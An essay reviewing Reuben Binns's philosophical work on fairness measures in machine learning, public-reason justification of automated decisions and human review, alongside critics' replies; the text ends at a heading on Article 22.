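# Reuben Binns on AI fairness and oversight, and the critics of that approach

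## Binns's work and the problem of defining a fair model

Reuben Binns is an associate professor of human-centred computing at the University of Oxford who works between computer science, law and philosophy. Binns received a doctorate in web science from the University of Southampton in 2015 and joined Oxford the same year, according to the University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns* page. From 2018 to 2020 Binns held a research fellowship at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advising on AI and data protection law. Binns is now co-director of Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute, as the university announced in *Reuben Binns appointed Co-Director of the Responsible Technology Institute*. Much of Binns's work concerns when an organisation may legitimately use an automated system to help make decisions about people. Binns has approached this question through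 the meaning of fairness, public reason (the requirement that those who use power justify it on grounds all reasonable people could accept) and the case for individual human judgment.

The fairness question comes from machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past records and uses them to predict something about a new person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another crime. If lenders or police treated some groups worse in the past, the model can learn that pattern. Computer scientists began proposing numerical tests for this problem in the mid-2000s, and by the time Binns wrote about it, they had more tests than any model could pass at once.

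### Why fairness measures conflict

Most of the tests measure group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups such as men and women. Statistical parity requires equal outcomes, so a lender would approve the same share of each group. Other tests compare errors, or the reliability of a warning, across groups.

A small example shows why these versions clash. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A risk tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, which is 40 people in the first and 16 in the second. Its flags are also equally reliable, since 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, including 10 and 4 who will not reoffend. But the first group has only 50 people who will not reoffend, while the second has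 80. Someone who will not reoffend therefore has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 5% chance in the second.

Better tuning does not help. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *t* for the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* for the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false alarm rate is then

*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, only the last factor can differ, and it is 1 in the first group and a quarter in the second. With *t* and *v* equal, a tool that catches any reoffenders has the same false alarm rate in both groups only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool never raises a false alarm. Its operators could raise the second group's rate to 20% by flagging twelve more people there who would not reoffend, but then only half of the people flagged in that group would reoffend.

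The same arithmetic explains the best-known dispute in the field, which concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

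Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a model should treat similar people similarly, a requirement known as individual fairness. They wrote it as the inequality D(M*x*, M*y*) ≤ d(*x*, *y*), where d is the distance between two people in the respects that matter for the task, M is the model, which assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and D is the distance between the two people's probabilities. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) gives the example of two college applicants with nearly the same grades and test scores, so d is 0.01. A model gives one of them a score of 0.9 and the other, who comes from a less wealthy family, 0.7. The difference in treatment is 0.2, twenty times what the rule allows.

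Individual fairness conflicts with statistical parity whenever a model's scores run higher for one group. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues give a short proof in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). Equalising the groups' results after scoring requires adjusting the scores by group, so two people from different groups with identical features and scores get different results. The distance between them, d, is zero, so the individual fairness inequality allows no difference in their results. The proof is sound, but it depends on how d is defined. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define it using only non-sensitive features, so group membership does not affect it.

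### Discrimination, luck and history

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) asks what moral concern fairness measures are supposed to capture. The paper appeared in 2018 at the first FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Early researchers described their aim as avoiding discrimination, so Binns begins with two philosophical accounts of what makes discrimination wrong and finds that neither fits algorithms well.

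Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever have defended versions of one account, which locates the wrong of discrimination in the decision-maker's state of mind, such as contempt for one group or a standing preference for another. Present-day models have no such states, so on this account they cannot discriminate. The account can still apply to the people involved. A developer may build in a bias on purpose or negligently overlook one, and a model that learns from many prejudiced human judgments may reproduce a wrong for which those people share responsibility. But the account offers little help when a model produces a large disparity without anyone's ill will.

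On the other account, the problem is generalisation. An employer who turns down a smoker because smokers are on average less productive (an invented statistic) has not considered this particular smoker. This account is too broad. A deterministic model gives the same output to any two people with the same attributes, so every such model would discriminate by design. Binns answers the objection to generalisation with an argument from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. If the employer replaces the question about smoking with a productivity test, the employer is still generalising, now from test scores to behaviour at work, and some people who do badly on the test would have worked well. Perhaps people resent generalisation when it is crude, in which case a more accurate model would answer part of the complaint.

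If neither account explains what is wrong with an unfair model, another is needed, and Binns turns to egalitarianism, the family of views on which people should be treated as equals and some inequalities should be prevented or corrected. "Fairness" in the technical literature is then best read as a placeholder for several egalitarian concerns, about which egalitarians disagree. Some want to equalise welfare, others resources, and others what people are able to do. A refused loan affects resources, while a ban from an online forum affects something else. Technical work also mostly assumes that everyone values a given outcome the same way.

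The right standard may also vary between parts of life, an idea Binns takes from Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice". A test seems acceptable for a job but not for the right to vote, even if everyone has the same chance to take it. So equality of opportunity may suit hiring or insurance, while airport security may call for searching all groups at equal rates, even if their actual risks differ, because searching one group more damages social solidarity. Binns does not assign COMPAS to a sphere, but personal liberty looks closer to voting than to a job, which is some reason to doubt that a measure suited to hiring will suit risk scores.

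Luck egalitarianism, which accepts inequalities that come from people's free choices and seeks to correct those that come from bad luck, applies more directly to COMPAS. COMPAS did not use race as a variable, but it did use facts such as having family, friends or neighbours with higher rates of crime, and nobody chooses the family they grow up in. Binns finds such variables objectionable partly because they correlate with race, but also in their own right, because a defendant did not choose them. Elizabeth Anderson had objected, however, that luck egalitarianism abandons people who choose to care for dependants instead of earning a wage. Binns extends her objection to people who stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to do some good there, and who perhaps should not get a worse risk score for it.

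Some egalitarians think the injustice of an inequality depends on how it came about, a view Derek Parfit labelled "deontic". Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen applied a similar thought to racial profiling: if a statistical generalisation holds partly because of what the majority does or fails to do, the majority cannot simply cite it as a fact. In the COMPAS dispute, this raises the question of why recorded rates of reoffending differ. Binns grants that the answer may not settle which fairness measure to use, so a court official could accept the argument and still not know what to do. Binns also notes that the facts that bear on a person's responsibility, such as life experience and economic circumstances, are often missing from the data.

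### The argument that group and individual fairness need not conflict

Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) came closer to practical advice. Many researchers thought the two kinds of measure expressed rival principles. They associated individual fairness with consistency, Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike, and group fairness with egalitarianism. Binns replies that consistency gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities count. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one of them sat the exam in a second language. A panel that rates the second-language applicant as better qualified has built an egalitarian judgment into its measure of similarity.

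The main example is college admissions. Applicants from group A score lower on the SAT, the US college entrance test, than applicants from group B. Suppose the admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers group A's scores by 100 points on average. It can then treat a 1500 from group A as similar to a 1600 from group B, which is individual fairness with an adjusted distance, a kind of adjustment Dwork and colleagues had envisaged. Or it can adopt statistical parity, on the working assumption that injustice explains the gap. If the panel instead believes that the gap reflects free choices, such as how hard people study, it can compare raw scores or adopt equal calibration. This group measure requires predicted chances to match actual frequencies equally well in each group, and it allows unequal rates of admission.

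| The panel's belief about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices explain it | Similarity on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures explain it | Similarity on scores adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict between individual and group fairness is between raw similarity, which rests on the belief that the gap between groups is benign, and statistical parity, which rests on the belief that it is unjust. Adjusted similarity and equal calibration also conflict, but in that case the individual measure is the one that corrects for injustice. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason. In Binns's reading of the COMPAS dispute, equal false alarm rates reflect an assumption of structural bias, and equal calibration reflects an assumption that the disparities are benign. Binns adds that neither individual nor group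 measures deliver individual justice, which would mean judging each case on its own merits.

### Whether the conflict disappears or moves

Binns shows that people who blame injustice and people who credit choice can each find a suitable measure in either family. But the panel's members may still disagree about why group A scores lower, and a rejected applicant from group B with a 1590 may disagree with them too. Binns says that such applicants cannot object that their raw scores were better unless they dispute the assumption about causes, but many of them would dispute it. It still seems worthwhile to argue about causes instead of whether individuals or groups matter more. Evidence about, say, paid test preparation can bear on the dispute about causes, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the other one.

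The measures also match the assumptions neatly only at the two extremes. Suppose the gap is 160 points, and the panel attributes 100 to adversity and 60 to choice. Adding 100 points will probably leave group A with a lower admission rate, while statistical parity would also cancel the 60 points that the panel considers fair. Binns holds that each family has a version that fits any set of assumptions, but works out only the two extremes. Adjusting by group average also gives an applicant from group A with a comfortable upbringing the extra 100 points and a poor applicant from group B none, although the poor applicant has the better claim on luck egalitarian grounds.

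The closest published reply appeared at the next FAccT conference. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) take up another of Binns's examples, a bank whose records show women repaying loans less often than men. Clerks may have let men pay late, which distorts the record, or women may more often be single parents, which makes repayment harder. Binns had counted both as unjust. Hertweck and colleagues build the most plausible general rule they can from this, which is that statistical parity should be enforced if and only if the groups start with equal potential and either faulty measurement or injustice produces the gap. They then argue against both the "if" and the "only if".

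In one of Hertweck and colleagues' cases, discrimination keeps mothers from one group poor, so they live near polluting factories and their children more often develop a severe congenital disorder. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraine. A perfectly accurate test would send more of the poorer group to therapy. Injustice explains that difference, but equalising the treatment rates would deny therapy to a child who needs it or give a healthy child migraines, and nobody would be better off. In the other case, rescue drones sent out after a flood save more lives in a crowded city than in the suburbs, and two groups live apart because of a mild preference for their own company. No injustice produced this pattern, but a policy that gives the suburban group a tenth of the city group's chance of rescue still seems unfair. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example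 is weaker.

The therapy case shows a serious flaw in the table above. For unjust structures, the table lists statistical parity or a group-adjusted measure, and either would be a mistake in this case. But Binns wrote only that parity "might be appropriate" under that assumption, so the case refutes a firmer rule than his. It also doesn't refute the compatibility claim, since the individual and group versions are both wrong here. The table doesn't account for who gains and who loses from each decision, and Hertweck and colleagues suggest that later work should start there.

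Fleisher agrees with Binns that nobody can build a similarity measure without prior moral judgments, and concludes that individual fairness therefore cannot define fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, as does a risk tool whose makers raise everyone's score for no reason. Fleisher also argues, more awkwardly for Binns, that some moral values may have no common scale. If such values matter to a task, no single distance can express how alike two people are, so a group measure might serve some moral views that an individual measure could not. In a related complaint, *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats similarity between people as an "essentially contested construct" and faults technical papers for playing this down.

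One formal difference between individual and group fairness remains. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) propose in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that a breach of individual fairness can always be shown with a small set of people, often just two, whereas a breach of group fairness cannot. This matters to someone contesting a decision, because one person can bring evidence such as "they got in with lower grades". But the comparison proves little until both sides accept the same measure of similarity, which brings them back to Binns's question.

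### What later research took up

Later authors have used the two papers in different ways. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, cites the earlier one for the view that fairness is wider than discrimination, and adds the example of pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, which harm every customer and so would be missed by comparisons between groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) accepts the 2020 argument but overstates it, calling the ideas behind group and individual fairness "actually the same", whereas Binns claimed that they are compatible and can serve the same motives. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adopts the point about worldviews within a causal model. The *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports Binns's argument but, in the same passage, lists the conflict between group and individual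 fairness as an open challenge.

Mathematical work has mostly continued as before. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, call the conflict "fundamental" and derive conditions under which a model can satisfy both demands. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) recounts an older result, that individual fairness brings group parity only if the two groups have similar distributions of features. It also recounts a remedy, which is to require similar treatment within each group but not across groups. This resembles Binns's adjusted distance without the moral reason, because it permits different treatment of an applicant from A and an applicant from B without requiring a justification.

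The 2026 survey by Benítez-Peña and colleagues shows the same split. They list Binns's 2020 paper as the seminal philosophical work on the trade-off and report its argument that the conflict may come from how people apply the measures to data shaped by social inequality. But their own definitions leave group membership out of similarity, which is the assumption Binns questioned. Most of the methods they review have adjustable weights for the two kinds of fairness, and they find little guidance on how to set them. Choosing a weight requires a belief about what caused a disparity. The tests also use a narrow range of data, with COMPAS, the Adult income data and the German Credit data each appearing in about a fifth of the studies.

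Unstated moral assumptions are common across the field. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, examines a proposal to make a model both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data about the disadvantaged group. The proposal's mathematics may be correct, but its designers did not ask whether it is fair to increase surveillance of people who are already watched more than others.

Binns has also questioned how far political philosophy can guide the design of models. In slides for a 2021 talk, *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, Binns asked whether researchers should build "overarching political principles" into constraints on classifiers at all, and who is responsible for correcting an injustice. Dwork and colleagues cited John Rawls, who wrote about the basic institutions of an idealised society. Michelson reports the criticism that standards of that kind give little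 practical guidance and do not specify what present decision-makers owe. Binns had already written in the 2020 paper that even when an organisation is right about the causes of a disparity and competent in adjusting for it, people can still ask whether it should have the power to use such a model on them.

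## Whether automated decisions can be justified to the people they affect

Binns had already addressed that question of power in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017). The main example is a bank whose credit scoring system automatically refuses a customer a loan. If the bank is accountable to the customer, it must give the customer an account of how the system works and why it suits the purpose. The customer then accepts or rejects the account. If the customer rejects it, the bank may have to revise the decision, have a member of staff review the application again, or face some other sanction. Binns notes that writers on accountability often skip this last stage, although it raises the hardest problem, which is what kind of account should satisfy the customer.

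Some of the bank's assumptions are about what counts as good evidence. Online lenders have judged borrowers by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. A lender may think such correlations are good enough, while a customer may think that only real causes of repayment should count. Other assumptions are moral, such as that it is fair to judge one person by how others have behaved. Reasonable people disagree about both kinds of assumption, so someone's standards have to prevail. Accountability may become a formality that approves whatever the system produces if the bank's standards prevail, but if the customer's do, a person with unusual standards could reject even the most accurate and careful system.

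### Reasons that everyone could accept

Binns's answer is public reason, which philosophers developed mainly as a limit on the laws a state may impose. In David Estlund's example, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has direct access to God's will. Similarly, the bank must defend its system on moral and factual grounds that all reasonable people in the society could accept. Binns suggests that these grounds might include equal basic liberties for everyone, equal opportunity and "a just distribution of income and wealth", but does not commit to a list. The bank example assumes that public reason applies to private companies. Binns notes that some theorists apply it this way, and allows that governments may rightly face stricter standards than companies.

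Without an agreed list, the test works best on clear cases. Suppose landlords have turned away tenants because of their religion, and a rental agency trains a scoring model on the landlords' decisions. The landlords could not have defended their choices on shared grounds, so the agency cannot defend a model that repeats them. Car insurance is a harder case because being a woman may correlate with careful driving without causing it. Binns leaves open whether a causal link between two such facts would count as what John Rawls called a "plain truth", available to citizens generally.

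Public reason also limits which complaints count against a decision, so a decision can be justified even if the person it affects rejects it. If the rental agency removes the old bias from its data, tenants of the religion that landlords used to favour will find it harder to get a home. They cannot ask for their advantage back, because membership of a religion is not a reason for better treatment that everyone could accept.

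Binns considers two objections. The first is that the test is redundant, because a democracy's laws on discrimination and data should already have met it. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that a breach of the law may come to light only when an organisation has to explain itself. Having to give reasons also makes the organisation state its goals and constraints, which matters because a system that maximises one outcome without suitable constraints can do a lot of harm.

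The other objection is that nobody can explain some models. Binns answers that many organisations use simpler models, such as decision trees, and that researchers have promising methods for explaining single outputs of complex ones. He adds that if a bank can only say that a neural network produced the answer, "we may decide that their justification fails by default". This last reply seems the best of the three, because it holds even if the explanation methods turn out to work poorly, and it makes the organisation that chose the model bear the consequences of its opacity.

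### What people think of explanations

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested how four styles of explanation, taken from the technical and legal literature, affect people's sense of justice.

| Style | What the person learns | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact counted for or against them | Existing debts counted as minus 7 |
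| Sensitivity | What would have to differ for another result | £2,000 more income would have secured the loan |
| Case-based | What happened in the most similar past case | A driver much like this one had an accident the next year |
| Demographic | How people in the same categories fared | The bank froze the accounts of 1.5% of women |

The participants read about fictional people in five situations: applying for a loan, seeking a promotion, buying car insurance priced on driving data, losing a seat on an overbooked flight, and having a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Every case ended badly for the person, since people are most likely to want an explanation for a bad outcome. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, whether they understood the process, whether it used appropriate factors, whether it was fair, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

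In the first experiment, 19 people came to a lab and talked through 15 cases each. One objected that an explanation was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage", the complaint about generalisation that Binns had discussed in the fairness paper. Several were happier with a refusal if the person could have acted differently, and one approved of a loan refusal because the explanation gave the applicant alternatives. Another found it hard to answer questions about fairness because a computer just does what people tell it.

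The second experiment divided 325 online participants into five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 cases. Four of the groups each received a different style of explanation, and the fifth received none. The researchers had dropped the airline cases because nearly everyone in the lab thought them very unfair. Style made little difference here, except to ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, in the loan cases only, whether the process was fair. These tests compared the four styles with one another, not with the group that received no explanation.

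In the third experiment, 65 people saw loan and insurance cases in which four companies had turned down the same person, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time the style affected ratings of the process and the factors in both kinds of case, and ratings of what the person deserved in the loan cases. Case-based explanations were rated lowest, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and focus on the details of the case instead. People may also have firm views about which facts a company should use, and these facts were the same whatever the style. Showing people four explanations side by side may also prompt them to look for differences. Someone who gets one refusal letter has nothing to compare it with, so the result from the second experiment is probably the better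 guide to most real decisions.

Ratings like these cannot show that a decision is justified. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves rather than taking them from a working model, and they did not test whether the explanations were faithful to a model's logic. Participants had no way to tell a true explanation from a false one. The researchers warn that explanations may be only "comforting stories", and that a style of explanation could inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases. Low ratings are also weak evidence that a decision is unjustified, since the tenant who has lost an unfair advantage would presumably give one.

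The study is still useful to someone who accepts Binns's account of accountability. A customer who does not understand the bank's reasons cannot judge them, and ratings can reveal that lack of understanding. Participants in the lab also raised considerations without prompting, such as whether the applicant had any control over the facts that counted. These are candidates for grounds that everyone could accept. But the responses of 19 people recruited in an affluent university city cannot show that everyone does accept them, and none of the participants had a loan at stake.

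### Justifying the whole system

The participant who approved of being told the alternatives was responding to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), is much warier of these explanations, at least when governments give them. A child protection system might tell parents that they can avoid losing their child by giving up alcohol, starting mental health treatment or moving to a new home. The parents would learn how to keep their child, but the state would also gain power over how they live. The parents also could not check why these changes matter or whether they were chosen with the family's interests in mind.

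Pamuk does not think publishing the model's details solves the problem. Few citizens can understand them, and officials often can't either, so both depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system. The usual techniques for explaining a complex model build a simpler one that approximates it, and the approximation may be poor. This is a reason to be less hopeful than Binns was in 2017 about methods for explaining single outputs.

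Pamuk would instead have officials justify the whole system to the public. They would have to defend the target they set, how well the developers trained the system to meet it, and how the system distributes benefits and burdens. Pamuk's best example is the algorithm the UK government used to predict A-level grades after school-leaving exams were cancelled in the pandemic. It relied on each school's past results and on how students ranked within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one of them which ranking would have earned an A would have missed the problem. Because the government had explained its aims, which included limiting grade inflation, the public could trace the pattern to officials' choices. Protests followed and two senior officials resigned, although Pamuk considers the algorithm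 to have been legal.

Pamuk also criticises Binns by name, arguing that if a justification has to meet a rational standard beyond political dispute, citizens become "passive recipients" of reasons and have no say in what counts as a good one. Pamuk would let officials appeal to partisan values and leave the verdict on their justifications to legislatures, public hearings, the press and protest.

Binns and Pamuk are closer on what needs justifying than this suggests. Binns wrote that a system's goals may matter more than how it reached a particular output, and gave the example of whether a search engine favours popular results or authentic ones. The bank's customer also has an active role, since rejecting the bank's justification can lead to a sanction. But the customer acts alone and cannot see whom else the bank refuses, which is information Pamuk's proposal would supply.

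They differ more over standards, and Binns could draw a reply from another of Pamuk's cases. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk wants the government to disclose how it defined terms such as "antisemitic" and how it weighs mistaken revocations against missed threats, so that the public can challenge the policy. But foreign students cannot vote, and a government might give a frank, partisan justification that most voters accept. The students would then need a standard that does not depend on who wins the political argument. Pamuk leaves violations of rights to the courts, which partly addresses this worry. But a system with a good overall justification can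 still act on a false record about one student, and that student seems to be owed reasons too.

### Whether shared values can be biased

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, doubts that shared values are a safe standard. Toleration, equality and freedom of conscience are liberal values, and a society that relies on them will favour the liberal versions of every religion and philosophy. Agreement does not make a value right, and people find it hardest to notice the faults of values they have grown up with. Benton therefore wants societies to audit their moral assumptions from one generation to the next. Many countries also do not share these values, so public reason cannot supply a worldwide standard, though Benton thinks it remains viable among liberal societies.

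Benton's example is a social media user who writes that Allah is the only God and that all others are false. A platform that filters posts for liberal values might remove this one, and a later generation might regard the removal as discrimination. The example is weak against Binns because public reason restricts the grounds on which people exercise power over each other, not what they believe. Someone can believe that there is one God and still support other people's freedom to worship differently. The platform would struggle to defend the removal on grounds that reasonable believers could accept.

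A defender of Binns could also reply to the proposal for an audit that auditors need a standard of their own. If they find that a society's idea of equality leaves some people out, they are using equality to correct that idea. Binns already expected the common principles to come from reflective equilibrium, a process in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. If the auditors appeal to values that the society does not share, they need to explain why anyone should accept their findings, but Benton leaves the method of auditing to later research. Binns wrote about reasonable people within a society and did not promise a global standard. It remains unclear which society's principles apply when a bank in one country buys a model from another country.

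These replies do not resolve Benton's central worry. If every reasonable member of a society shares a prejudice, a model that embodies it will pass Binns's test. One could define people with the prejudice as unreasonable, but then most of the moral judgment would lie in deciding who counts as reasonable.

### Whether claims of bias need public justification

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) use public reason against the people who criticise algorithms. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, they argue that someone who calls an algorithm biased in a policy document or a campaign is making a moral demand on others, and that such demands need public justification. They are criticising the common definitions of algorithmic bias, not Binns's work in particular.

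Muralidharan and colleagues also begin with a bank, whose algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. On many definitions the algorithm is biased because it adds to an unjust inequality. Muralidharan and colleagues think that people who have or seek power over others may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. They count disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist among people who reason flawlessly from equally good evidence. Even with this strict standard for disagreement, they argue, the common definitions of bias fail for two reasons.

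First, the definitions assume that inequality is bad in itself. This implies that making well-off people worse off would be good in one way even if it helped nobody, which some reasonable people reject. They may think it matters more that everyone has enough. Second, the definitions assume that anyone who adds to an unjust pattern acts wrongly. Taylor Swift's ticket sales may widen inequalities that have unjust causes, but it is hard to believe that she should stop selling tickets.

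A medical example shows how their alternative works. Trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. An algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. An egalitarian would object to this disparity, but Muralidharan and colleagues would not call the algorithm biased, because every patient is better off than before. If it detected only 89% in the first group, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and using it on that group would be unjust under every reasonable theory of justice. They count an algorithm as biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust even under the most permissive reasonable theory, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are shirking their responsibilities. A lender that rejects Black applicants and accepts white ones with the same risk profile is still biased on this account.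 The bank in their opening example probably is not, provided that its algorithm predicts repayment equally well for both groups.

One could resist this conclusion by weakening the requirement. As Garofalo notes in *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification*, many philosophers find a strict version too demanding and treat public justification as one reason among others. An egalitarian demand could then be legitimate even if some reasonable people rejected it. Garofalo thinks this overlooks separate reasons for institutions to require public justification, so the requirement might still bind a regulator. Holm, in *Policing the Borders of Bioethics*, finds it plausible that the requirements differ between kinds of discussion. Muralidharan and colleagues admit some uncertainty about the scope of their requirement, but they apply it even to someone who corners a technology executive in a restaurant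 and harangues them about bias. That seems too broad, because such a person has very little power over the executive.

A second reply Binns could make is that the bank is exercising power too. Muralidharan and colleagues ask whether the critic can justify the demand to the bank, while Binns asks whether the bank can justify the refusal to the applicant. A member of the minority could reasonably reject the principle that lenders may pass on the effects of past discrimination, just as the bank could reasonably reject the principle that they must correct for it. If both principles fail, public reason does not favour leaving the algorithm as it is. Muralidharan and colleagues could answer that a bank which declines to lend is not imposing its will on anyone. That answer is somewhat persuasive for a private lender in a competitive market, but much less so for a government that uses a similar model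 to allocate benefits.

### Whether Binns's account of fairness passes

The same problem arises within Binns's work, because even egalitarians disagree about the concerns that Binns takes the word "fairness" to stand for. Some of Binns's egalitarian claims easily meet the standard of public reason. Hardly any reasonable person would deny that a rental agency should treat tenants of different religions as equals, and Muralidharan and colleagues agree that direct discrimination is wrong.

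It is harder to find agreement on the more specific ideas. Neither libertarians nor egalitarians who follow Elizabeth Anderson would accept the luck egalitarian premise behind Binns's objection to scoring defendants on their families. People can agree on "a just distribution of income and wealth" while disagreeing about which distribution is just. Factual disagreements are also a problem. In Binns's admissions example, the choice between raw and adjusted test scores depends on why one group scores lower, and if reasonable people disagree about that, neither answer is a plain truth.

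Whether a model passes Binns's test, that the reasons must be acceptable to all reasonable people, depends on how strictly one reads it. On the strict reading, a decision-maker may act only on conclusions that no reasonable person could reject. Most egalitarian corrections would then fail, but so would many uncorrected models, since leaving a disparity alone also rests on a contestable view of its causes. On a looser reading, the decision-maker needs reasons that everyone can recognise as relevant, such as equality of opportunity, even if people weigh them differently. Rawls allowed for this, since he thought citizens could reason publicly from several conceptions of justice. Binns's wording sounds strict, but Binns also declined to presuppose any particular form of public reason.

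The two papers fit together better on the looser reading. One college could defend adjusted scores by pointing to adversity, and another could defend raw scores by pointing to effort, provided that each gave its evidence, but neither could say merely that the model predicts well. An applicant whom one college rejects and the other would have accepted may still fairly ask why the first college's view of the evidence should decide, and on this reading the college can draw no further answer from public reason.

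## Individual justice, human review and data protection law

Suppose an applicant did badly in the exam because she spent that year caring for a dying parent, and neither college's model records such things. Neither college's view of the evidence covers her complaint. She wants individual justice, which for Binns rules out generalising from other cases. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it.

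### Why models generalise

A scoring model works from a fixed list of facts and gives the same score to people who match on all of them. A longer list divides people into smaller groups, but the model still scores each person by what it learned from others. Binns argued in 2020 that even individual fairness is a kind of group measure, in which each group consists of the people at one point on the chosen scale of similarity. A human reviewer may do better by looking at information the model never received, or considering mitigating circumstances that nobody thought to list.

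In *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, Binns (2018) thinks that people often treat the results of machine learning as if they came from an all-knowing intellect, when machine learning mostly resembles a simple rule for predicting from past counts. Both ideas come from Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and could therefore foresee the whole future. His simple rule is that if something has happened on all *n* past occasions, the chance that it happens next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). So if 98 earlier borrowers with the same features all defaulted, the next has a 99% chance of defaulting. That figure comes only from counting earlier borrowers, and the next one may still repay.

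Binns argues that a bank cannot always collect enough data for its model to catch the exceptions, because the data may never exist. A bank that refuses everyone with a low credit score has no record of which of them would have repaid, and a prison that never releases prisoners it considers high-risk cannot learn which of them would not have reoffended.

Individual justice also has drawbacks. Two reviewers who each judge cases on their own merits may decide identical cases differently, and their discretion leaves room for prejudice. Binns sees two main challenges. One is reconciling individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, and the other is that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly. If a bank's staff reconsider only the refusals that customers complain about, only customers confident enough to complain get individual justice.

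The argument from fixed lists is weaker against language models than against the scoring models Binns had in mind. A language model can read the applicant's letter about her parent, and hardly any two letters are the same. Binns could reply that the model still responds in ways it learned from other people's text, but a human reader also relies on past experience of other people.

### Schauer's objection

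Frederick Schauer, whose productivity test example Binns used in the fairness paper, holds that all assessment of individuals works this way, and that an apparently individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Jason's *Book Review of Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* recounts a similar example, in which inspectors test pit bulls one by one instead of banning the breed. A dog that attacks a child-like doll might just be having a bad day. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, give a more everyday case, in which we infer that two people are a couple because one calls the other "sweetie" and usually only couples talk like that.

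In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) uses this argument against a general right to have a person decide one's case. Models can use evidence about an individual and people can rely on statistics, so Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He allows one narrower objection, which depends on the kind of evidence used. If a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, its owner can reasonably guess while she is out that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees the blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because he would have noticed if it were not blue. Guesses like the owner's may be good enough for predictions, but they are a worse basis for punishing past acts. If an agency penalises a benefit claimant for fraud because similar people often cheat, it would have penalised her even if she had been honest, so the penalty gives her no reason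 to be honest. Huq thinks governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, to which this objection does not apply.

Schauer's objection seems to succeed against the strict definition of individual justice. A reviewer who excuses the applicant's bad exam relies on the generalisation that caring for a dying parent makes it hard to study. But the reviewer can also recognise the importance of a fact that nobody had listed in advance. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) similarly contrasts people, who can examine someone's circumstances as a whole, with data-driven rules, most of which have fixed inputs. Individual justice would then mean being open to unexpected reasons, which is a matter of degree. This definition is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the claim that only people can provide individual justice.

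It is also unclear how often people do provide individual justice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether judges already follow predictable rules. They suggest paying particular attention to the decisions that algorithms cannot explain, since individual circumstances may explain those better. Some of those decisions may deliver individual justice, but others may be arbitrary.

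### Article 22 and decisions in several stages

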